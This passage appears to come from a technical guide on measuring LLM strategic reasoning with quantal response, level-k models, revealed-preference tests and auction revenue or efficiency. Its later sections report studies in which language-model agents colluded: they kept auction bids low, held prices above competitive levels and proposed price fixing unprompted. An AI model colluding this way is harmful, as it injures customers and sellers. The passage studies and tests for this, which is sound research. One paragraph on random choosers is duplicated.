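*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* also reports $\lambda$ multiplied by the average gap between the best and worst payoffs. This product has no units, but it depends on which moves the game allows. In the example it is $0.98\times7.2$, or about 7.1. If the agent could also bid 100, that bid would win every time and lose 40. The gap would then be 47.2 and the product about 46, even if the agent never bid 100.

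Sampling temperature causes a further problem because it enters a formula of the same form. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and picks a token with probability proportional to $e^{\text{logit}/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses this similarity to treat the logits of menu options as utilities. Suppose a model's logits for the four bids equaled their expected payoffs. The fitted $\lambda$ would be 1 on average at a temperature of 1 and 4 at a temperature of 0.25, so the same model would look four times as rational at the lower temperature.

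The relationship is this simple only when the model answers with a single token. If the model reasons first, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning. With an open-weight model that answers directly, researchers can avoid the problem by reading the logits. In other cases, they have to report the temperature with any $\lambda$.

### A constant bluffing rate predicts better

Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated $\lambda$ for five of the seven models in the bluffing game described earlier, where players claim a number at least as high as their secret number. The other two models had too few valid moves. They also tested how well the logit formula predicted whether a model with a secret number of 3 or lower would bluff. They fitted the formula to 70% of the games and applied it to the remaining 30%, using five different splits. The simplest alternative they compared it with left out payoffs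 and gave each model a constant bluffing rate.

The last two columns show the geometric mean of the probabilities that each method assigned to the model's choices in the held-out games. Tossing a coin would score 50%.

| Model | $\lambda$ (95% interval) | Bluffing rate | Constant rate | Logit formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 (0.93–1.31) | 11% | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 (0.73–1.00) | 29% | 55% | 50% |
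| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 (0.70–0.86) | 71% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 (0.56–0.68) | 63% | 52% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 (0.47–0.58) | 73% | 54% | 50% |

The constant rate did better for every model. The $\lambda$ values in the table come from a fit to all the claims players could make. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted the formula only to the decision whether to bluff, $\lambda$ fell to zero for almost every model. GPT-4o-mini's $\lambda$ of 1.11, the highest of the five, therefore did not help predict when it would bluff.

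The equilibrium did little better. In equilibrium, players with a secret number of 3 or lower bluff two thirds of the time. This rate predicted Claude Haiku's and DeepSeek V3's bluffing about as well as their own rates did, because their rates happened to be close to it. But only players with a 1 or a 2 bluff in equilibrium, whereas Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1 and 88% of the time with a 3.

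The $\lambda$ estimates also used incorrect payoffs, taken from the same simplified model as the benchmark's old bluffing target. In that model, an unchallenged bluff earns the claimed number plus 2. A formula with the correct payoffs might predict better, so these results are stronger evidence against the published estimates than against quantal response in general.

In the prisoner's dilemma, $\lambda$ was zero for all six models with usable data. A value of zero normally indicates random play, but the models cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten. The logit formula cannot make cooperation, the less profitable move, more likely than defection, so its closest fit to steady cooperation is a 50% chance of each move. An evaluator who reported only $\lambda$ would have described very regular behaviour as random.

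Pechon-Elkins and Chun also simulated players with a known $\lambda$ and checked whether their method recovered it. With 18 or more games, the estimates were almost unbiased, so a shortage of data does not explain the poor predictions. But the simulated players were programmed to follow the logit formula, so this check cannot show whether language models follow it.

A similar held-out test would work for auctions. The baseline could be a model in which the agent bids a fixed share of its value, plus some random variation. If the logit formula does not predict bids in new sessions better than this baseline, there is little reason to interpret $\lambda$ as a measure of rationality.

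### Level-k models and the beauty contest

Level-k models assume that players reason correctly but stop after a limited number of steps. In the beauty contest, players pick numbers from 0 to 100 and the closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and picks two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and picks 22.2. In general, level $k$ picks

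$$50\times\left(\tfrac23\right)^k,$$

ignoring the small effect of the player's own number on the average. Only infinitely many steps lead to the equilibrium of 0.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, each player believes the others are a mixture of players who reason fewer steps ahead. The model assumes that the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\tau$. If $\tau=1.5$, a two-step player believes that 40% of the others are at step 0 and 60% at step 1. Their average choice is $0.4\times50+0.6\times33.3=40$, so the two-step player picks two-thirds of that, 26.7. A three-step player picks 23.9.

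To fit either model, researchers ask an agent for many guesses and find the mixture of levels, or the $\tau$, that makes those guesses most likely. If an agent picks 33 in seven of ten runs and 22 in the other three, the level-k estimate is roughly 70% level 1 and 30% level 2. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) used both methods to compare early reasoning models with standard ones. The reasoning models scored at least one or two levels higher, but that comparison is now of historical interest.

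Players at higher levels do not always do better. People in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment chose 36.7 on average, which made the target about 24.5. A level-2 player would have come closer to that target than a player at any higher level.

### Why one move can fit several levels

A guess near 23 fits both a level-2 player and a three-step player in the cognitive hierarchy model. The estimated number of reasoning steps also depends on the assumed starting point. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model picked 44.4 at every temperature. That is less than one step of reasoning from a starting point of 50, but two steps from 100, the highest possible number, because two thirds of two thirds of 100 is 44.4.

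Auctions can be even less informative, since some can separate level 0 from the higher levels but cannot tell the higher levels apart. In a second-price auction, a player at any level above 0 should bid its value, because that is the best reply whatever the others bid. In the three-bidder first-price auction, if level-0 bidders bid at random between 0 and 100, level 1's best reply is to bid two thirds of its value, as an earlier table showed. This is also the equilibrium bid, so every higher level bids the same.

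*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from bargaining. Two players each demand part of a pool of ten coins, and both get nothing if their demands total more than ten. If a level-0 player demands 6, a level-1 player demands the remaining 4. A level-2 player expects a demand of 4 and so demands 6, the same as a level-0 player.

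### Games with a different move for each level

To avoid this ambiguity, Zhang and Sarkar built four games in which each level implies a different move, up to level 9 or 10. In one game, two players each request between 50 and 70 points and receive what they request. A player gets a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for requesting exactly 1 less. A level-0 player requests 70, a level-1 player requests 68, a level-2 player requests 66, and so on down to 50.

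A model could solve that game by repeatedly subtracting 2, without comparing any payoffs. In another game, five players sit in a ring and each requests between 1 and 20 points. A player gets a bonus of 10 for requesting exactly 3 less than the left neighbour, and a bonus of 3 for requesting exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. From level 0 to level 9, the correct requests are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Subtracting 3 stops working after 11 because, with bonuses included, requesting 8 would earn 18 points, while requesting 18 earns 21.

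Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model saw 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the level. The table shows how often the models chose the exact best reply.

| Game | Level described, Sonnet | Level described, other three | Past moves only, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
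| Requests from 50 to 70 | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49% | 84–88% | under 3% |

Sonnet was within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time. Its individual reasoning steps were nearly all correct, but against deeper opponents it usually took one step too few, placing the opponent one level too low and then replying correctly to that mistaken belief.

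The last column shows that the same model can appear to reason deeply in one game and poorly in another. The models had to infer the opponent's level from noisy past moves, which Zhang and Sarkar generated with the logit formula. In the demand game, only about half of these moves matched the opponent's level exactly, and most of the others were lower. A model that averaged the moves would have misjudged the level, although this may explain only part of the large drop. In the all-pay auction, most errors were by one level.

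### Do models play at a fixed level?

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* argues that a language model retrieves a level of reasoning it associates with a type of game and keeps to it. In the paper's beauty contest, each Qwen 2.5 model's guesses clustered around one or two numbers, while human guesses were spread over several levels. Raising the temperature widened the clusters without adding new ones. An evaluator who wants a human-like mixture of levels would therefore need to combine different agents.

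The paper's other evidence comes from a ten-round game in which four players choose how much of 20 tokens to put into a common pool. Each token in the pool pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing nothing earns a player the most in any single round. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. Even when the prompt identified the final round, the largest model contributed its usual amount at every temperature except one.

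This shows that the models did not learn or plan ahead in that game, but it is weak evidence that they reason at a fixed level. Contributing nothing is the best choice for a selfish player at every level above 0, so a steady positive contribution doesn't match any of those levels. The study also covers only one family of older models, and newer ones can behave differently. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, and Zhang and Sarkar's models mostly adjusted their level when the prompt described the opponent's level.

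A low guess in the paper does not always indicate deeper reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when the researcher stored its weights with four-bit precision, 44.5 with eight-bit precision and 39.2 with sixteen-bit precision. The guess of 0.9 corresponds to about level 10 reasoning, but it was a side effect of compression.

### Fitting noise and depth together

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) combine both kinds of model in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*. They ran 22 language models through 13 games, 30 times each, at a temperature of 1. They assume that reasoning levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean $\tau$, and that a level-$k$ player chooses by the logit formula with $\lambda=\gamma k$, so players who reason more deeply also make fewer errors. $\tau$ is meant to capture the language model's reasoning, and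 $\gamma$ the influence of the particular game.

OpenAI's o3-mini had or tied for the highest $\tau$ in seven games, DeepSeek-R1 in five and OpenAI's o1 in four. Scores varied widely between games. o1 scored 4.7 in the basic competitive game but 0.1 in the basic version of a game resembling the prisoner's dilemma, where IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite model had the highest score of all 22 models, 3.9. A model that chose to cooperate in that game would score near zero for the reason given above, so a low $\tau$ does not necessarily mean shallow reasoning.

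Some of this variation may also arise because the effects of $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are hard to tell apart. Suppose a game has two moves, one of which always earns 1 point more. A level-$k$ player picks the better move with probability $1/(1+e^{-\gamma k})$.

- If $\tau=1$ and $\gamma$ is very large, the 37% of players at level 0 choose at random and everyone else chooses correctly. Together they pick the better move 82% of the time.
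- If $\tau=3$ and $\gamma=0.6$, players reason more deeply but make more errors at each level. They also pick the better move 82% of the time.

Repeating this game measures the 82% more precisely but cannot show whether the average level is 1 or 3. Jia and colleagues estimate both parameters separately for each game, and illustrate the method with a game that has two moves per player. Games with more moves, like Zhang and Sarkar's, would provide more information for estimating the parameters.

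### Revealed preference and GARP

In a revealed preference test, an agent repeatedly divides a budget between goods whose prices change. Some combinations of choices contradict each other, even though no single choice is right or wrong.

Suppose an agent has 100 points to spend on goods A and B.

| | Price of A | Price of B | Agent buys | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 A and 40 B | 80 |
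| Budget 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 A and 20 B | 80 |

In budget 1, the agent could have bought the bundle it chose in budget 2 and kept 20 points. It chose 20 A and 40 B instead, which revealed that it prefers that bundle. Its choice in budget 2 revealed the opposite preference, so no stable preference for more of both goods can explain both choices.

The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including longer chains in which an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when all of them can be explained by one utility function that is continuous, concave and increasing (more is always better).

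Afriat's cost efficiency index measures how serious a violation is. A chosen bundle counts as preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most a fraction $e$ of the budget, and the index is the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. Here each rejected bundle cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.80. If one had cost 80% and the other 95%, the index would be 0.95, because removing either comparison breaks the contradiction. An index of 1 normally means that the choices are fully consistent.

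Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose the agent had bought 33.3 of each good in budget 1. That bundle also costs exactly 100 points in budget 2, so choosing 40 A and 20 B there still contradicts the first choice. But the contradiction disappears for any $e$ below 1, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem, provided the agent spends its whole budget.

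### When random choosers pass

Passing a consistency test is informative only if an inconsistent agent would probably have failed it. For example, if a test uses two budgets with the same prices but one is larger, no agent can fail, because the smaller budget can't buy a bundle that uses up the larger one.

Even the two budgets in the table are a poor test. A contradiction requires buying fewer than 33.3 units of the cheaper good in both budgets. A random chooser does so a third of the time in each, so only one random chooser in nine violates GARP. The average index across all random choosers is 0.98, so a score of 0.98 on these two budgets is no better than random choice.

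Only one in nine random choosers therefore violates GARP, and the average index across all random choosers is 0.98, so an agent that scores 0.98 on these two budgets does no better than the average random chooser.

The remedy is to simulate random choosers on the same budgets and compare their scores with the agent's. More budgets help a lot, because each pair of budgets is another chance for a contradiction, and 25 budgets contain 300 pairs. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 99.9% of random choosers violated GARP across 25 budgets.

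A random-choice benchmark does not detect agents that follow a simple rule. An agent that always spends half its points on each good never violates GARP, even if it ignores prices when dividing its points. An evaluator has to look at the purchases themselves to detect such rules.

### Language models on budget tasks

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a set of 25 budgets for each of four pairs of goods: two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for oneself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. They ran each set 100 times and also tested 347 people. The table gives the lowest and highest of the four average index scores.

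| Subjects and format | Average index |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, standard wording | 0.997–0.999 |
| People, standard wording | 0.963–0.985 |
| GPT-3.5, prices as points per unit instead of units per point | 0.698–0.901 |
| GPT-3.5, eleven options instead of a free choice | 0.780–0.908 |

With the standard wording, GPT-3.5's choices were more consistent than people's. When one good cost twice as much as the other, splitting its points equally between them would have bought twice as many units of the cheaper good, but the preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated imply buying about four times as many. But restating the same prices the other way round made its choices much less consistent.

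In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and money-sharing tasks with four later models. Average consistency scores were between 0.994 and 1.000 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and between 0.953 and 0.994 for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. All four scored significantly higher than random choosers. Putting all 25 budgets into one prompt made the small models less consistent but did not affect the larger two. Multiple-choice answers also lowered the small models' scores.

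These models are old too, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, model, version and type of choice. Anyone testing a current model should therefore mix several descriptions of the same budgets in one test, so that contradictions between descriptions count as violations. Andrews recommends this and also suggests using more than two goods, since extra choices cost little to collect from a language model.

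Even a perfect score is not evidence of skill against opponents, because a budget task has no opponents and GARP does not restrict which goal the agent pursues. For example, an agent that always bids its full value in a first-price auction acts consistently, as if it wanted to win as often as possible without losing money, but it never earns a profit.

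## Using revenue as an outcome measure

Revenue measures the seller's result. A seller can use it to compare how much different auction designs earn from a given group of bidders, but it does not measure how well those bidders play. If the same bidder wins under both designs, each extra dollar of revenue comes out of the winner's profit.

*InfoBid* (Yin, 2025) uses revenue to compare ways of informing bidders about their own values. Ten GPT-4o agents bid in second-price auctions in which only the seller knew these values. The seller could reveal each value exactly or give some bidders only a rough idea. Revenue was highest when high-value bidders learned only that they were in the top tier and what that tier's average value was.

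A simplified version with three bidders shows why this can work. Suppose the seller tells the two bidders with the highest values only the average of their values. Neither can do better than bidding that average, so it becomes the price. Expected revenue is then 62.5, halfway between the top two bidders' expected values of 75 and 50, compared with 50 if every bidder knows its own value. The bidders' average combined profit falls from 25 to zero, although none of them has made a mistake.

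### Overbidding and collusion

The table gives averages for three bidders with values from 0 to 100.

| What the bidders do | Format | Revenue | Bidders' total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the equilibrium | Either | 50 | 25 |
| All bid 10% above value | Second-price | 55 | 20 |
| Two collude, and the one with the lower value bids 0 | Second-price | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| All bid a tenth of value | First-price | 7.5 | 67.5 |
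| Two bid three quarters of value, the third bids 0 | First-price | 50 | 16.7 |

Confused bidders can raise revenue, as in the second row, where the same bidder wins as before but pays 10% more. The winner loses money in the 17% of auctions where the second-highest value is more than 91% of the highest. Yet a single bidder who corrected the mistake would raise its average profit only from 6.7 to 6.9.

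Collusion has the opposite effect. In the third row, two bidders know each other's values and agree that the one with the lower value will bid 0. That bidder would have lost to its partner anyway, so it gives up nothing, and its partner pays less whenever theirs are the two highest values. The price is now the lower of the outsider's value and the higher of the partners' values, and it averages 41.7. A distance measure would give the partner that bids 0 an average error of 33.3, although the scheme is skilful and profitable.

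In the fourth row, the winner pays a tenth of the highest value, so revenue is 7.5, a tenth of 75. Revenue alone does not show whether the bidders are colluding or confused. A bidder with a value of 60 bids 6 and earns 19.4 on average. If it bid just over 10, more than either rival ever bids, it would win every time and earn almost 50. A bid of 6 is therefore a serious mistake in a single auction, but it may be sensible in a long series.

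Low revenue can easily arise without collusion. The bidders in *Engineering Simplicity* each took part in a single second-price auction, with no messages and no shared history, so they could not collude. If GPT-4o bidders always bid $3.30 below their value, which was their average underbid, the average price would still fall from $24.50 to about $21.20.

Learning can also lower revenue, as in the repeated second-price auction described earlier, where the losing agent's bids stayed below its value. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) reports that setting a reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept, does not remove this loss of revenue, no matter how many times the auction is repeated.

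### Errors that cancel

In the last row of the table, revenue equals the equilibrium prediction although nobody bids correctly. The higher of the two active bidders' values averages 66.7, and revenue is three quarters of that, or 50. Those two bidders also earn their usual 8.3 each. The problem is visible in the third bidder's profit, which is zero, and in the bidders' total surplus, which is lower as a result.

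Predicting human revenue from simulated bidders is also risky because the two can err in opposite directions. In second-price auctions with correlated private values, GPT-4o's average error was 10.7% of the average benchmark, close to the estimated 9.3% for people. But 80% of the human bids that missed the benchmark were too high, while 92% of GPT-4o's were too low. Shah and colleagues point out that the direction of errors matters for revenue. In first-price auctions, both people and GPT-4o mostly overbid. A seller who used GPT-4o to choose between the two formats would therefore probably overestimate the advantage of a first-price auction.

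### Unequal revenues from rational bidders

Rational bidders can fail a test based on revenue equivalence, which checks whether first-price and second-price auctions earn the same revenue. If all three bidders are risk-averse, with $\eta=0.5$ in the earlier formula, they bid four fifths of their value in a first-price auction. Expected revenue is then 60, compared with 50 in a second-price auction.

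Unequal bidders can also produce a revenue gap between first-price and second-price auctions. Suppose there are two risk-neutral bidders, a strong one with a value between 0 and 100 and a weak one with a value between 0 and 50. In the first-price equilibrium, neither bids more than 33.3. With a value of 50, the weak bidder bids 33.3 and the strong one only 21.5, because the strong bidder faces less competition. The first-price auction earns 23.0 on average and the second-price auction 20.8. An evaluator who gives agents different value ranges should expect revenue to differ between the two formats.

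Equal revenues do not prove that the bidders are rational. If three bidders bid half their values in a first-price auction and three quarters of their values in a second-price auction, both formats earn 37.5.

### Two prompts in a repeated first-price auction

In an appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether language-model bidders would keep bids low. In March 2024, they ran 24 series of 300 first-price auctions, each between two GPT-4 agents. Both agents valued the item at the same amount $v$, which stayed fixed at 1, 3.2 or 10 throughout a series. After each auction, the researchers told each agent whether it had won and the lowest bid that would have won. They also gave it its results from the last 100 auctions and its own notes.

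In the equilibrium of a single auction, both agents bid $v$ and earn nothing, because either could profitably outbid a lower bid. If both instead bid close to zero in every auction, each would win half the time and earn almost $0.5v$ on average.

The researchers ran two versions of the prompt 12 times each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. One added that lower bids lead to lower payments and so to higher profits when the agent wins, while the other added that higher bids make winning more likely.

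| Reminder in the prompt | Average profit per agent | Implied revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bids mean higher profits | $0.115v$ | about $0.77v$ |
| Higher bids win more often | $0.006v$ | about $0.99v$ |

The last column follows from the profits because the item always sells, so the two agents' profits and the seller's revenue add up to $v$. A true and seemingly harmless sentence about auctions changed revenue by more than a fifth of the item's value.

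The experiment does not show which agents were more rational. With the second reminder, the agents bid close to equilibrium, but in this auction the equilibrium bid is also the bidder's full value, so an agent that always bid its value would look the same. With the first reminder, the agents earned much more, but they may have done so by following a hint to bid low. The experiment did not test whether an agent would raise its bid if the other agent bid higher. Giving the two agents different values would at least separate equilibrium bidding from bidding one's full value.

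### Later evidence on collusion

Most later work studies sellers that set prices, for whom collusion means high prices instead of low bids. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their pricing experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Average profit was 27.2, compared with 22.3 in the one-round equilibrium and 33.75 for a monopolist, so collusion was not limited to GPT-4. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that optimising the agents' prompts for profit made prices more stable and tacit coordination stronger.

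*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that collusion weakens when the agents differ. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents told to care about long-run profit kept prices 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about past prices. With more long-run agents, the markup rose to 36% for three but fell to 3% for five. A large and a small model still kept a markup of 21%, with the small one following the large one's lead.

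These studies infer collusion mainly from prices and profits. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that this is not enough, because a cartel lasts only if its members punish undercutting. They copy a running market, force one agent to cut its price in the copy, and compare its rival's response with the same rival's behaviour in the original. Both versions use the same random seeds, so later differences should come mostly from the price cut. A rival that maximises its current profit also lowers its price, by 29% to 44% of the cut, so only a stronger response counts as punishment.

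Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished the price cut, matching it in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The researchers also trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different scripted rivals. Two of the resulting agents earned almost identical profits, about 1.5 times the equilibrium level, when each was paired with a copy of itself. One pair ignored a forced 10% price cut, while the other matched it and made it unprofitable. Only the second pair therefore enforced the high price, and that result held in only four of nine training runs.

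Keppo and colleagues defend outcome measures by arguing that high prices harm customers whatever causes them. This argument is sound, and it also applies to sellers, since low revenue harms them whatever causes it. But evaluating rationality requires identifying the cause, because the same revenue can come from a clever strategy or a misunderstanding.

Evaluators can adapt the price-cut test to auctions. Suppose two bidders value an item at 100 and keep bidding 50, so each earns 25 on average. The evaluator forces one to bid 60 in a single round, which raises its profit in that round to 40. If that bidder then returns to 50, a rival maximizing only its next-round profit might bid 61, while one punishing the higher bid might bid close to 100. The first bidder earns nothing in that round either way, so the evaluator should measure the size and duration of the response as well as the lost profit.

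### A report of price fixing

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post by the LessWrong user lechmazur, describes more explicit coordination. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models told to maximise their profit, traded for eight rounds in a sealed-bid double auction. They could message each other, but the prompt contained no suggestions for how to use the messages. Sellers proposed minimum prices, asked each other not to undercut, and offered to take turns winning.

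OpenAI's o3 read the records and scored the illegality of each model's conduct from 0 to 10. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

The messages are good evidence that these models would propose price fixing without being asked. The report gives only weak evidence of how often they succeeded, because it does not compare prices or profits with a competitive prediction or with scripted traders. The judge, o3, was also one of the thirteen models tested. Some of the flagged messages were between a buyer and a seller, such as an offer to ask 70 if the buyer would bid 70. Such an agreement may exclude rivals, but it can also be ordinary bargaining.

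A stronger test would use the same value draws with and without messages and check whether sellers' profits rose. It would include scripted traders as a baseline, have people check a sample of the judge's scores, and force one seller to undercut an agreement to see whether the others responded.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) made part of this comparison in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Five GPT-4.1 sellers valued each item at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. They ran ten sessions with messages between sellers and ten without.

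| Condition | Average trade price (dollars) | Total seller profit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages, and a threat to shut down sellers with low margins | 96.26 | 378 |

Sellers coordinated more and asked for higher prices when they could send messages, but their measured profit was lower. The profit estimates are too uncertain to show that messaging reduced profit, but they provide no evidence that the attempted collusion increased it. The threat raised prices further without raising profit, presumably because the sellers made fewer sales. An evaluator who counted collusive messages or looked only at trade prices would have concluded that the sellers were doing well.

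### What to report beside revenue

The evaluator should report each bidder's surplus, or each side's surplus in a double auction. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) had GPT-5-mini agents trade electricity for 100 rounds. Buyers could otherwise pay the grid 20 cents per unit, and sellers could otherwise receive 10. The predicted price was 15 cents, but the actual price rose from about 14 to 18. Trade volume stayed high, while the buyers' gain per unit fell from about 6 cents to 2. The researchers attribute the price rise to sellers exploiting the buyers' costly alternative. However, simple learning algorithms also ended above 15 cents, at 16.5, so a price above the prediction is not by itself evidence of sophisticated strategy.

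An evaluator should compare revenue with what equilibrium bidders would have paid given the values actually drawn. Suppose a first-price experiment has two rounds, with highest values of 84 and 48. Equilibrium revenue would be 56 and 32, an average of 44. If the agents paid 46 on average, they overbid slightly, even though their revenue is below the long-run expectation of 50. This comparison removes variation due to the random draw of values, which can hide a difference between agents when there are few auctions.

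In a second-price auction with a reserve price of 50, three rational bidders leave the item unsold one time in eight, when all their values are below 50. Average revenue is 53.1 if unsold items count as zero and 60.7 if they are left out. A seller comparing reserve prices needs the first figure, because maximising the second would lead to a reserve so high that the item almost never sold.

In the earlier oil-lease example, the seller in a first-price auction earns 20 more when companies bid their estimates than when they bid at equilibrium, and half of that extra revenue is a loss to the winner. Reporting how often winners lose money, and how much, shows how far revenue depends on mistakes that real bidders could not afford to repeat.

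## Using welfare and efficiency as outcome measures

Unlike revenue, welfare in a single-item auction depends only on who wins, so three bidders who all bid a tenth of their value still reach 100% efficiency. Efficiency is also 100% whenever all the bidders follow the same bidding rule and a higher value always leads to a higher bid. Such bidders could be playing the equilibrium, colluding or misreading the payment rule, and efficiency would be the same.

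### Starting the scale at random allocation

Efficiency also looks high when nobody is choosing well. If one of the three bidders receives the item at random, the winner's value averages 50. The highest value averages 75, so random allocation already reaches 67% efficiency. A more informative scale puts random allocation at zero and the best allocation at 100%:

$$\text{rescaled efficiency}=\frac{W-W_{\text{random}}}{W_{\text{best}}-W_{\text{random}}}.$$

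An efficiency of 80%, for example, means average welfare of 60, which is only 40% of the way from random allocation (50) to perfect allocation (75). The table applies both scales to the three-bidder first-price auction.

| How the bidders play | Average welfare | Efficiency | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bid the same fraction of value | 75 | 100% | 100% |
| Two play the equilibrium, one bids half its value | 73.7 | 98% | 95% |
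| Two play the equilibrium, one always bids 0 | 66.7 | 89% | 67% |
| All bid at random between 0 and their own value | 67.0 | 89% | 68% |
| All bid at random between 0 and 100 | 50 | 67% | 0% |
| The lowest value always wins | 25 | 33% | −100% |

In the third row, one broken agent has little effect on total welfare. That agent never wins, but efficiency is still 89% because at least one of the other two bidders usually has a high value.

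The random baseline changes with the set-up. It is 75% with two bidders and 55% with ten. With three bidders whose values run from 40 to 100, it is 82%, because even the wrong winner values the item at 40 or more. An efficiency of 85% would therefore be good with ten bidders but poor in the three-bidder auction.

*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) used random allocation as the main benchmark for 400 human bidders. In each of 50 rounds, people met in pairs and bid artificial credits for a resource. The winner paid its bid, and the program shared the payments among all players. The resource was worth 1 to someone with low urgency. To someone with high urgency, it was worth 5 in one treatment, where high urgency occurred half the time, and 9 in another, where high urgency occurred a quarter of the time. Random allocation would achieve 75% of the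 best possible welfare in the first treatment and 67% in the second.

About 90% of participants did better than they would have under random allocation. Those whose bids were off by about one credit on average gained nearly as much as they would have from equilibrium play, and even large errors of three or four credits, out of the nine each player started with, left some gain. Welfare near the equilibrium prediction is therefore weak evidence that the bids were also near equilibrium.

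Evaluators also have to choose how to average efficiency over rounds. Suppose the bidder with the highest value, 90, wins the item in one round, and in the next round a bidder with a value of 5 beats one with a value of 10. The average of the two efficiencies is 75%, but pooling the rounds gives a total welfare of 95 out of a possible 100, or 95%. The pooled figure better measures how much welfare the market lost, while the average gives more weight to mistakes over low-value items.

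### Markets of random traders

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how much of a market's efficiency comes from its rules rather than its traders. They first had people trade in a computerised double auction with fixed supply and demand, then replaced the people with programs that named random prices. One kind of program could name any price, even one that would lose it money. The other faced a budget constraint, so a buyer could not bid above its value and a seller could not ask for less than its cost.

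The unconstrained programs' trading was little more than noise. With the constraint, efficiency rose close to 100%, which *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) describes as virtually indistinguishable from the human markets' result. Gode and Sunder concluded that the high efficiency of double auctions comes largely from their structure rather than the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

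The constraint alone produces much of the efficiency. A buyer never bids more than its value and a seller never asks for less than its cost, so a bid can meet an ask only if the buyer's value is at least the seller's cost. Every trade therefore creates a gain or breaks even. The fourth and fifth rows of the table above show a similar effect in a sealed-bid auction, where capping random bids at the bidder's own value raises efficiency from 67% to 89%.

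Repeated attempts also raise the efficiency of traders who choose prices at random. Suppose a buyer with a value of 80 bids at random between 0 and 80, and a seller with a cost of 40 asks at random between 40 and 100. On any single attempt, the bid is at least as high as the ask only one time in six. If they have up to 20 attempts, with new random prices each time, they trade 97% of the time. When each trader can submit only one sealed bid, efficiency depends much more on how well the traders choose their prices.

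Efficiency can fall short of 100% even when every trade is profitable, because the wrong people may trade. Suppose two buyers value an item at 100 and 60, and two sellers have costs of 20 and 70. The best outcome is a single trade between the first buyer and the first seller, for a gain of 80. If the first buyer instead trades with the second seller, and the second buyer with the first seller, the gains are 30 and 40, so efficiency is 70/80, or 87.5%.

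Later work qualified the 1993 result. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated it and found that it depended crucially on a detail of the trading rules that earlier researchers had overlooked. This is a serious objection to any claim that double auctions in general are efficient with random traders, but it is consistent with the broader point that rules can matter more than skill. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, makes the more limited claim that some market outcomes depend on how intelligent the traders are and others largely do not.

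Profit dispersion is one of the sensitive outcomes. It measures how far each trader's profit is from what that trader would have earned in equilibrium. If trader $i$ earns $a_i$ and would have earned $\pi_i$ in equilibrium, the dispersion among $n$ traders is

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i(a_i-\pi_i)^2}.$$

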